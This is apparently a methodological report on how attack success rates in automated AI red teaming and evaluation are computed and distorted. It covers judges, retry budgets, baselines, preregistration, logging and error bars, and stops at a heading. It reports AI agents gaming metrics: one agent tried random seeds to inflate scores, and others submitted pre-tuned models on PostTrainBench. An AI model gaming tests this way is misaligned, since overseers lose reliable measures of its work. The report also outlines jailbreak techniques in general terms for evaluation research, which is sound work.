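# Reporting Standards and Safeguards Against Metric Gaming in Automated AI Evaluation and Red Teaming

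## How an automated evaluation or attack search produces its number

In an automated evaluation, software sends test questions to an AI model and grades the answers, without a person judging each one. In automated red teaming, software writes inputs meant to make a model do something its developer has forbidden, sends them, and checks whether they worked. An input that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse is called a jailbreak. The result of either kind of test is usually a single percentage.

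People base large claims on those percentages. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes automated benchmark tests as a common tool for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use attack success rates to argue that one system is safer than another, that a fix worked, or that one attack method outperforms others.

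Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot, the target, helps with harmful requests. The team writes 50 such requests, called goals. For each goal, the pipeline writes one or more candidates, such as reworded versions of the request. Each submission of a candidate to the target is an attempt. A judge, which may be a simple rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, then decides whether the response counts as a success. If the judge finds a success on 5 of the 50 goals, the attack success rate (ASR) is 10%. The budget is the number of attempts and model calls and the amount of computation the pipeline may use on each goal. A held-out set is a group of goals that neither the software nor its operators may use before the final scoring. A run is one complete pass from first candidate to final score.

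Papers differ even in which fraction they report as the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that it is normally the share of goals the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded, as the name implies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), an early standard test suite for automated red teaming, defines it for each harmful behaviour as the share of test cases that succeed.

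### The same behaviour, a different number

Take the chatbot that really helps on 5 goals of 50, and change nothing about it. The reported figure can still go almost anywhere.

The success rate can change before the first attempt, when the team chooses its goals. If the team replaces ten requests that the chatbot refuses with ten mild ones that it answers, the success rate rises from 5 of 50 to 15 of 50. Something similar has happened in published work. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. That study had reported success rates between 31% and 52% on these prompts with no attack applied. One of the prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that violated nothing.

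Next the pipeline generates candidates and checks whether they are valid. Some will be garbled, longer than the rules allow, or reworded so heavily that the harmful request becomes innocent. Suppose the software fails to write a usable candidate for ten goals, all of which would otherwise count as failures. If it drops those goals, the score rises to 5 of 40, or 12.5%. If it lets the innocent rewordings through, the chatbot answers them and the score rises again.

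The settings used to query the target can change the score. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) the target generates could by itself shift ASR by up to 30% under older judges that searched responses for set phrases, presumably because a response that breaks off early has less room for a refusal. The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it, because hosts differ in how much text they let the model read and in the numerical precision at which they run it. Service faults can also affect the score. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) measured how consistently several AI models could break into one fixed system over 400 runs. The controlling software did not retry when Anthropic's service returned an "overloaded" error, so Claude's reported completion rate was lower than it would have been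 without those errors.

The choice of judge changes the result most. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model. One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data. A keyword rule, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, credited this attack with 144 successes out of 150. A trained classifier counted 94, and a language model following detailed written criteria counted 4. The attack ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and last under the written criteria. The researchers read the 50 final responses selected for one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help with the request.

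The three procedures in that study also differed somewhat in which response they scored. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem because its two judges scored the same 12 million stored responses from one model. One called 0.3% of them unsafe and the other 4.4%. Comparisons made with a single judge can still hold despite such disagreement. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), four judges re-scored one set of stored responses and all agreed on which of two prompt formats succeeded more often. They disagreed about the success rates, partly over whether to count a runnable outline with the harmful part missing. The two formats were versions of the same prompt. When attacks produce very different styles of response, the ranking can reverse from one judge to another, as the translation example shows.

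AI agents are harder for the judge to score because they act through tools as well as answering in text. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of red-teaming services for agents, notes that a response that appears to comply does not prove that the intended action took place, and that an action may have effects that the response doesn't show.

If the pipeline made several attempts per goal, it must select which responses to score and combine the verdicts into one result. The most generous rule counts a goal as successful if any attempt succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues sent one model the 50 requests with no attack applied. With one attempt each, all three judges found zero successes. With 100 attempts each, the keyword rule found 50 of 50 and the written criteria 25 of 50. The 100-attempt figures may still be valid, and they matter for a model that users can query repeatedly. A rough manual review also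 found that about 42% of the goals had at least one real success. But a bare percentage doesn't show whether it counts goals where the model failed on a single attempt or goals where it failed at least once in 100.

Whoever writes the report then chooses which rows to average. In this study, the keyword rule gives an average of 68.3% over the eight attacks, or 62.1% if the row for unmodified requests is included.

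### How the score feeds back

Pipelines differ in what the score can influence during the test. In a fixed benchmark run, it influences nothing. Every model gets the same questions, and a high mark on question 12 has no effect on question 13. The judge still makes mistakes, but the run does not select for them.

The people running an evaluation may adjust prompts and settings, look at the score and adjust again. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, lists tuning on the same questions that produce the final result among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the list for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. The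 guide does not cover red teaming.

An attack search has a built-in feedback loop. One of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested runs three parallel threads of up to three attempts each. A language model rewrites the request, the target responds, and a second language model scores the response. The score then guides the next rewrite or stops the search. The search produces up to nine responses, and the final scoring considers three of them. The model that scores responses during the search is the guiding judge, and the model that gives the reported score is the final judge. The paper discloses that the same language model did both jobs for this attack.

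In the most recent kind of pipeline, an AI agent writes the attack method itself. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that starts with more than 30 published attack methods, their past results and a scoring script with a fixed computing budget. The agent reads the results, writes a new method as code and submits it for scoring, then repeats these steps for around a hundred rounds. The methods compete on score, and each method is itself a search that the score influences. The agent can also edit the code, so it can change the conditions of the test as well as the attack. For the final scoring, the researchers used goals that the agent could not see.

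### Why a search finds the judge's mistakes

If a man weighs himself once on a cheap bathroom scale on an uneven floor, the reading may be off by a kilo in either direction. If he weighs himself twenty times in ten minutes, moving the scale from tile to tile and recording only the lowest reading, he will find the tile where the scale reads low. His weight doesn't change in ten minutes, so the lower reading comes from measurement error. This selection biases the result even if he doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

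A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates cannot distinguish real successes from the judge's mistakes. Most of what it keeps may well be real when the target is weak, but real successes are scarcer against a strong target, so mistakes make up a larger share. The score is therefore least trustworthy for the safest models. The effect can be large even with a good judge. In an illustration by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, given 50 independent attempts per goal, marks about 39.5% of goals as successes when the true number is zero. A guided search could produce even more false successes because it builds new candidates from those that last scored well.

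A search can exploit the test conditions as well as the judge. Late in one *Claudini* run, after the agent had stopped finding real improvements, it began manipulating the test conditions, for instance by trying one random seed after another. The training score improved dramatically, but the score on held-out goals did not. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark built to detect this kind of exploitation, uses the gap between public and held-out scores as evidence of whether a gain is genuine.

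However, held-out goals can't reveal that a search has exploited a flaw in the judge if the same judge scores them. A search that has learned that the judge passes any long, confident answer will do just as well on the held-out goals, so there will be no gap in scores to expose the trick. This is the reason to use a different judge, as well as different goals, for the final score. Mazeika and colleagues asked for both in 2024, after finding that several earlier papers had scored their methods on the same metric the methods had optimised.

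### Error, gaming and irreproducibility

A number can fail in three ways, and the remedies have little in common.

The translation case is an honest measurement error, since nobody tried to inflate the result. The keyword rule counted missing refusals, but the question was about harmful help. More data would not fix this. If we treat the 150 cases as independent, the usual 95% confidence interval around 144 of 150 runs from about 91% to 98%. That interval accounts only for sampling variation, and the stricter judge's 2.7% lies far outside it. Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish sampling variation from validity, meaning whether the test measures what it claims to measure, and they regard validity as the bigger problem in red teaming.

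Metric gaming means raising the score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. A person, an agent or a blind search procedure can do it, and it doesn't require bad intent. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives the example of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train a base model to perform better. Its maintainers had to re-audit the leaderboard after some agents used tricks such as submitting models that had already been instruction-tuned in place of the base model they had been assigned.

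A result is irreproducible when a second team, or the same team a week later, cannot get the same number. One cause is randomness. A language model acting as judge can return different verdicts on the same response, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) explains that a single call may therefore record a borderline response as a success by chance. Targets' responses also vary, even with the randomness setting at zero, because of how the hosting company batches requests. Another cause is incomplete documentation. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of their released code. The team had to run new experiments because the existing logs were too coarse to reanalyse.

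A reproducible number can still be wrong. The keyword rule will return 144 of 150 every time it is applied to the same saved responses, and a gamed score may be just as stable. A successful replication therefore rules out irreproducibility but not the other two failures.

### When one example is enough

Much red teaming doesn't need a rate. Its purpose may be to provide what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", which shows that a certain failure can happen so that someone can fix it. One verified example is enough, even if the attacker tried ten thousand candidates, tuned them on the request being tested and threw away all the unsuccessful attempts. The example does need a saved input, a record of the target's exact version and settings, and someone to check that the harmful behavior really occurred, because the claim fails if the judge's verdict on that one example is wrong.

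An attack search that finds nothing proves little unless the reader knows how many attempts it made and how many of them reached the target without a technical fault.

Rates and comparisons need far more support than a claim that a system can fail. *Claudini* reports that its best method got OpenAI's open-weight safety filter to pass 32 of 40 held-out harmful queries (80%), compared with 19 (47.5%) for the best earlier method. Any one of those 32, once confirmed, shows that the filter can fail. The claim that the new method is better rests on other facts: both methods had the same computing budget, the agent never saw the 40 queries, and the same test decided success for both. For each of its two runs of 100 rounds, the paper reports whichever method scored highest on those same 40 queries, so a reader comparing the two results would want to see how the other methods scored.

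## Deciding what counts as success, and how many tries, before the run

A team that wants to publish a success rate, or to rank one attack above another, makes several choices that move the result. If it makes them after seeing the scores, it can drift towards the ones that favour its own method without anyone intending it. A short plan, dated and saved before the first scored attempt, guards against this. For the chatbot with 50 harmful requests, it might read:

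| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With five responses per request, the attack gets usable help on more requests than asking plainly five times does |
| Success criterion | The response gives specific help towards the harmful request; a joke, a translation or a vague outline fails |
| Unit counted | Goals (50), not attempts (250) |
| Aggregation | A goal succeeds if any of its five responses succeeds |
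| Budget | Five target responses and at most 20 calls to the rewriting model per goal |
| Stopping rule | Use all five responses even after a success; end the run after goal 50 |
| Exclusions | Unusable candidates count as failures; retry service errors three times, then report them separately |
| Target settings | Exact model version, host, system prompt, temperature and length limit |

Other teams could reasonably fill in the right-hand column differently. A developer worried about patient attackers might allow a hundred responses per request, because one refusal is weak evidence that repeated attempts would fail.

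### When two rates can be compared

The claim comes first in the table because most of the other entries follow from it. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. The trial hasn't shown that the new treatment is better, however many patients it enrolled. The researchers argue that jailbreak papers commonly compare rates that are mismatched in this way.

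They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a population of goals, and conditions such as the attacker's access and resources. Two rates can support a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities are meaningful to compare. Two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, do not meet this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate measures the probability it is meant to measure, so the goals must be harmful in the intended sense and the judge must recognise success.

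Running everything through the same software guarantees neither condition. If a test finds 60% success on adult content and 20% on hate speech, the adult-content requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. Different procedures can still yield comparable results. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different tools for English and French, but the results are comparable if both tools apply the same definition well.

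### Defining success

A definition can be exact and still useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of calling a response undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". But many papers give no definition at all. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five defined harm in their own terms, 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, 23 gave none, and 18 left the judgment to the model that did the scoring (some papers fall into more than one group). The review covered only papers that describe their work as red teaming and appeared in major conferences and journals up to June 2025, so the counts leave out company reports and preprints.

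A usable criterion has to specify what kind of event counts. Nguyen and colleagues list four possibilities: a policy violation, the absence of a refusal, useful help towards a prohibited goal, and a completed task. The criterion also has to specify how good the help must be, and researchers disagree about this. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and actionable to count, while for harassment the text itself may be enough. Wan and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule when they labelled responses themselves. For weapons or hacking, they counted steps towards the goal even if the steps would not work, but for fake news or insults they required content that could plausibly cause harm. Both rules are defensible, but readers can't interpret a study's success rate without knowing which one it used.

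If the judge gives a score on a scale, the plan must also name the cutoff. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to one set of judgments on a five-point scale. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only the maximum score. With a different judge, on a scale from 0 to 10, moving the cutoff hardly changed the success rate because most scores were at one end or the other. A team can't know in advance how much the cutoff will matter with its own judge, so it needs a small pilot.

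Wan and colleagues ran such a pilot for their human labels. The first author labelled 520 responses from an earlier run, wrote the criterion based on them, froze it, and then labelled the study's 1,040 responses. The results exclude the pilot labels. Judges can disagree even over a well-written criterion, and here one person did all the labelling. That person could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false, so the labels are a stated reference point rather than the truth.

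### Counting goals or attempts

Suppose the pipeline makes five attempts on each of 50 goals and records 20 successes, spread over ten goals. The success rate is 8% by attempt and 20% by goal. Either figure can be the right one, depending on whether the evaluation is meant to measure how often a single attempt succeeds or how often at least one of five does.

Averages cause a similar problem. If an attack succeeds on 4 of 40 fraud requests and 5 of 10 harassment requests, the overall rate is 9 of 50, or 18%. A team that averages the two category rates instead gets 30%.

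A metric's name may not show how it was calculated. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" in two senses for attacks built from several templates. Some papers count a goal as a success if any template works on it. Others calculate each template's success rate over all goals and report the highest. If two templates each work on a different half of the goals, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 50%. The plan should therefore state the rule in words or as a formula.

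### Why more tries raise the rate

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given goal. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, a single try succeeds 1% of the time. The same attack succeeds at least once 4.9% of the time with five tries, and about 98% of the time with 392.

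The formula can't convert a published single-try rate into a best-of-K rate, because goals differ in difficulty. Suppose two chatbots each help on 1% of single tries across 100 goals. One has a 1% chance of helping on every goal, so 392 tries per goal will break about 98 of them. The other always helps on one goal and never on the other 99, so 392 tries per goal will break exactly one. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by trying each goal repeatedly.

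Chouldechova and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this in the open-weight model Llama 2 13B Chat. As they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, the single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed on one try, while more of them moved from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

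The number 392 comes from a published comparison that they reanalysed. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat they reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for an established attack that searches for a string of text to append to the request. For their own method, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. For the established attack, they ran 500 search steps per request and drew a single response.

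So the 0.89 roughly measures how often at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 0.31 measures how often a single response did. Chouldechova and colleagues simplified slightly by treating the selection as if the judge itself had looked at all 392 responses, though their experiments suggest that this makes only a modest difference. They propose a fairer test that would use 392 of the 500 strings the older attack produced and count a request as a success if any of them worked. The older attack might still do worse on that test, but the published numbers don't show whether it would.

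### A baseline with the same number of tries

If repetition alone can raise a rate this far, an attack has to succeed more often than repeating the plain request does. Chouldechova and colleagues made this comparison using the 160 requests from the earlier jailbreak study whose "harmful" prompts they had reviewed. That study compared 17 attacks, with about 50 tries per request, against a baseline of one response to each plain request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best attack reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each unmodified request 50 times at temperature 2.0, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

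The best attack beats the published baseline by 57 points but beats plain repetition by only about five, and most of the other attacks, with rates below 0.6, do worse than repetition. The five-point gap is uncertain because the two studies used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges largely to agree. The 0.83 is also a poor estimate of how often the model gives dangerous help, since many of the 160 requests weren't harmful. But it shows that a single plain response is the wrong baseline for an attack that gets 50 tries.

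A matched baseline sends the unmodified requests to the same model, using the same generation settings and collecting the same number of responses as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting it next to a single-try baseline and separately counting the calls needed to construct the attack. If the attack method includes choosing a temperature, the baseline should too.

Suppose plain requests succeed on 4 of 50 goals with one try and on 15 with five, while the attack succeeds on 20 with five. The attack then succeeds on 16 more goals than the single-try baseline, but only five more than the baseline with the same number of tries. If the attack's 20 successes include only 12 of the 15 goals that plain requests achieved in five tries, it gained eight goals and lost three, which a team would miss if it reported only the totals.

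### How the budget can reverse a ranking

Changing the budgets of two attacks can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two on the open-weight model Vicuna, using 50 requests. One was a template that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request. Under the original settings, the story template got one response per request and succeeded on 32%, while the rewriting attack ran five parallel searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When they gave the story template five responses per request and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, the story template rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%.

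Nguyen and colleagues point out that the rewriting attack had fewer responses and also lost four of its five starting points, which changes the prompts it can discover. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 82-point swing comes from the number of tries. For the story template, only the number of responses changed, so its rise from 16 requests to 33 is easier to interpret. But the researchers ran each version once and don't claim that the difference would recur.

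*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example of a reversal because it changed only the number of calls to the target. It used 200 requests and a small Llama 3.1 model. After five calls per request, an attack in which a language model refines the prompts had succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and one that sends random variations of the request had succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 calls, the figures were 91.5% and 96.0%. A paper could therefore recommend either attack with accurate numbers, depending on whether it stopped at five calls or 100.

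He and colleagues therefore report a curve showing the success rate at every budget from one call up to the limit. They count every response the target generates as a call, even when several arrive in one batch. They count target calls because every attack of this kind has to query the target, providers limit and monitor such queries, and an outsider can count them. Computation is much harder to estimate when the target is a closed commercial model.

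Attacks that make the same number of target calls can still differ in total computation, however. Among the attacks that search or sample, the one that needed the fewest target calls, 3.9 per request on average, could call its own rewriting model many times before it sent anything to the target. He et al. count those calls separately. The standard success rate gives a success the same credit whether it took one query or the entire budget, so *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that shrinks as a successful attack uses more steps. This score makes attacks easy to rank, but readers can't tell from it whether an attack succeeds rarely in few steps or often in many. Nguyen et al. prefer separate figures for this reason, and a curve with the call counts beside it preserves more information.

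### When to stop and what to leave out

Most attack searches stop working on a goal after the first success, and He and colleagues do the same. This saves money and still allows them to draw the curve. But the stopping point relies on the first judge's verdict, so if a second judge later rejects that success, there are no further responses to score for that goal. A team that expects to re-score its responses should use the full budget on every goal, or at least on a sample of them.

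The run as a whole also needs a stopping rule. Suppose the chatbot's true success rate is 10% and a team hopes to report at least 20%. If the team fixes 50 goals in advance, it has about a 2.5% chance of seeing the ten or more successes it needs. If it instead checks the results after the first ten goals and stops if at least two have succeeded, it has about a 26% chance of being able to report 20% or more. Each additional check raises that chance.

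Exclusion rules should also be set before the run, because a reason to drop a case is easy to find once its result is known. Huang and colleagues noticed that their judge counted some responses consisting entirely of special marker tokens as successes, and they sensibly filtered these out. But a team that looks for such errors only in a rival's results will bias the comparison, even if each removal is justified. The plan should specify how to handle empty responses, garbled candidates and service errors, and the same rules should apply to every method and to the baseline.

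### One model, two scores

Test conditions matter as much for capabilities as for attacks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and scores how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, lists two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same set of games.

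The main difference is the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The two headline runs also used different reasoning effort settings, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. With both harnesses at "max", the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap.

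OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for such features in July. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its products use them. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a minimal interface shared by all developers allows a like-for-like comparison. Stating the claim explicitly resolves the disagreement, because the Standard score suits claims about how models compare under one set of conditions and the Provider Adapter score suits those about what Astra can do with its developer's own memory features.

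Comparing a score from one harness with a score from another is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. The improvement is still very large, but comparing 99.9% with 7.8% also credits the new model for the effect of changing the test.

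ARC Prize's testing policy now requires it to report the two harnesses separately and label each result. Under the policy, every score comes from a single run, with no averaging, and no run on the semi-private games may cost more than $10,000. But every cost ARC Prize lists for Astra exceeds $17,000. ARC Prize may have waived the limit or may count costs differently, but the announcement doesn't mention the discrepancy. A plan that sets a budget should also include a place to record departures from it.

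Settings can also change without the team's knowledge, for instance when a provider updates a model behind an unchanged name. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a safeguard in which its software compares the model identifier returned with every response to the version named in the plan, and aborts the run if they differ.

### Leaving room for exploration

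Red teamers may object that a good search follows up on surprises, which can't be planned. The most interesting failure may be one that nobody thought to define, and fixing the success criterion and the number of attempts in advance could make the search worse at finding it.

This objection to planning the search is fair, but the plan only has to govern the run that produces the published rate. Before that run, the team can change prompts, judges and budgets as often as it likes, as long as it labels the results exploratory. It then freezes the method, writes the plan and tests the method on goals it hasn't used.

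*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies this idea to models instead of goals. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and a rule for which future models would qualify. They couldn't have tuned the configurations to the test model, because it didn't exist yet. Six qualifying models came out later. The researchers used only the first for the confirmatory test and labelled their analyses of the other five exploratory.

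Fixed criteria can even help guide a search. Before each experiment, *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived its thresholds with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and recorded what it would conclude from success and from failure. Its first three tests failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. It reports the pilot results that shaped its choices alongside the confirmatory ones.

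Plans can also contain mistakes. The physics study leaves a flawed criterion unedited, as the reference for the experiments that ran under it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a stricter plan, under which any recorded deviation downgrades every claim in the study to "descriptive only". Its fourth study had one deviation, so the paper gives no verdict there. That rule is hard to abuse, but it could discourage a team from recording small deviations. A plan could instead say which claims each kind of deviation affects.

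A confirmatory run's main drawback is the data it uses. If a team sets aside 20 of its 50 goals for the final test and succeeds on ten of them, it can report 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30% to 70%. If the team needs a more precise estimate, it needs more goals, and it's better to find this out while writing the plan than after using all 50.

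## Recording every attempt and reporting raw counts

A plan fixed in advance only helps if someone can check whether the team followed it, so the pipeline has to record each attempt as it happens, including the failures. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a badly defined or badly judged success rate later unless they logged their data "at a very granular level". Their own study of how settings and repetition affect the success rate needed many responses to the same request under the same settings, and existing logs were too coarse for this. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings, or about 240,000 responses per model, for two models.

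### What each entry should contain

An appendix to Nguyen and colleagues' paper lists the minimum record needed to reproduce a result. A team needs to store much of it only once per run, such as the success criterion, the source of the goals and the judge's instructions. For each attempt, the record includes every prompt and response in order, the search that produced them and the resources used up to that point. It also includes the scores and decisions that stopped the search or selected a response, as well as failed calls and retries. The table presents these items as log fields and adds two more, each candidate's parent and the time. A search stream is one chain of rewrites, and an attack may run several side by side.

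| Field | What to save | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | ID, exact text, category, source | Someone swapped or dropped goals |
| Run and stream | An ID for each | The team pooled several runs, or ran more searches than it reported |
| Candidate and parent | Exact text sent, the candidate it came from, the goals used to build it | The attack was tuned on the goals that test it |
| Target and settings | Model version, host, numerical precision, system prompt, temperature, length limit | The provider changed the model, or two methods faced different conditions |
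| Seed | The random seed, or a note that none was available | The result depends on one lucky seed |
| Full response | Complete text and, for agents, every tool call | The judge passed a translation, a joke or nonsense |
| Judge outputs | Each judge's version, raw scores, cutoff and verdict | The cutoff moved, or the code converted a score wrongly |
| Cost | Calls to the target, rewriting model and judge, counted separately, with response lengths | One method had a larger budget |
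| Time | Start and end | An outage affected one method, or attempts continued after the planned end |
| Error status | Normal, timeout, blocked by the service, unreadable | The software counted a fault as a refusal |
| Decision | Rewrite, retry, stop, keep or discard, with the reason | The team stopped or discarded selectively |

Nguyen and colleagues' paper contains a good example of why raw judge scores matter even when there is a verdict. The judge that follows written criteria gives each response two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is. The published method rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1, averages them and counts anything above 0.5 as a success. A response with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails. If the code divided each rating by 5 instead, the same response would score 0.6 and pass. The thesis behind the paper omits the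 rescaling step from its formula, and according to the paper, the code still needs checking. Anyone with the saved ratings could recalculate the verdicts both ways.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments fall short of the standard they propose. They documented no attempt history for any request, and the thesis doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received.

Some settings will be unknown, particularly for commercial models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a shared format for evaluation results that marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in a default. The format also gives every run its own identifier, because two runs with the same listed settings may still differ in unlisted ways. The paper cites the language model LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because the test was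 run with different software.

### A sample log

Suppose a cooking chatbot is told never to give out recipes for pancakes or waffles, and a pipeline tries to get both. The search stops working on a recipe when the guiding judge scores a response above 0.7. A separate final judge passes a response only if someone could cook from it. This example omits the target's version, the settings, the seeds and the times to save space.

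| No. | Goal | Stream | Candidate | Response (summary) | Guiding score | Final verdict | Tokens | Status | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pancakes | A | c1, plain request | Declines | 0.1 | Fail | 40 | Normal | Rewrite |
| 2 | Pancakes | A | c2, from c1 | None | – | – | 0 | Timeout | Retry |
| 3 | Pancakes | A | c2, from c1 | Repeats the request in French | 0.8 | Fail | 95 | Normal | Stop, keep |
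| 4 | Waffles | A | c3, plain request | Declines | 0.1 | Fail | 38 | Normal | Rewrite |
| 5 | Waffles | A | c4, from c3 | Praises waffles, gives no recipe | 0.4 | Fail | 120 | Normal | End stream |
| 6 | Waffles | B | c5, from c3 | Full recipe with quantities | 0.9 | Pass | 310 | Normal | Stop, keep |

The final judge found a success on 1 of 2 goals (50%), in 1 of 5 responses (20%) and in 1 of 6 attempts (17%). The guiding judge's verdicts would have given 2 of 2 goals. A reader can also see that the pancake search ended because the guiding judge misclassified a translation as a recipe. Another rewrite might have worked, so the 50% may be too low.

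### Why a percentage needs its counts

A success rate of 80% could be 4 of 5 or 32 of 40, and the second is much stronger evidence. The denominator may also be a subset that the reader doesn't know about. In the earlier example, plain requests succeed on 15 of 50 goals with five tries, an attack succeeds on 20, and 12 goals appear in both groups. The attack's success rate is 20 of 50, or 40%, across all goals, but 8 of 35, or 23%, on the goals where plain requests failed. Both figures are correct, and a team could call either one its attack success rate. The question of which candidates and goals may be left out of the denominator is large enough to need separate treatment.

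Averages over several experiments raise the same problem. The 68.3% average under Nguyen and colleagues' keyword rule is 820 successes in 1,200 cases. Including the row for unmodified requests adds 150 cases but only 19 successes, which lowers the average to 62.1% (839 of 1,350). With the counts, a reader can calculate either average, or the average for a different selection of attacks.

The choice between averaging over goals and averaging over categories can even decide which attack wins. Here Attack A is the earlier example with 40 fraud goals and 10 harassment goals, and Attack B is a rival tested on the same goals:

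| | Fraud | Harassment | Average over goals | Average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 18% | 30% |
| Attack B | 12 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 24% | 15% |

Attack B does better when results are averaged over goals, and Attack A does better when they are averaged over categories. Averaging over categories makes each harassment goal count four times as much as each fraud goal. The team may want this if it cares equally about the two kinds of harm, but then it should say so and report the counts.

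### How much 50 goals can tell you

Raw counts also let a reader calculate the sampling uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and a standard error beside every score. For yes-or-no outcomes with success rate p on n goals, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate. This interval works well with many questions but is unreliable for small samples and extreme rates. After 0 successes on 50 goals, for example, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the attack never works.

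The Wilson interval is a better choice for the sample sizes common in red teaming. For s successes on n goals, with z = 1.96, its limits are

(s + z²/2 ± z√(s(n − s)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

The published 32% for the science-fiction template on Vicuna, with one response per request, came from 16 of 50 requests. The interval for that count runs from about 21% to 46%, so the result is compatible with any rate in that range across similar requests. For 0 of 50, the interval runs from zero to about 7%.

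A success rate below an upper limit of 7% can still allow many successes over repeated attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their plain requests, the number that succeeded under the written criteria rose from 0 of 50 with one response each to 25 of 50 with 100 responses each. Both results are plausible if every attempt on every request had a 0.7% chance of success. About half the requests would then succeed within 100 tries, but trying each of the 50 once would still produce no successes about 70% of the time.

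### Why 1,000 attempts are not 1,000 observations

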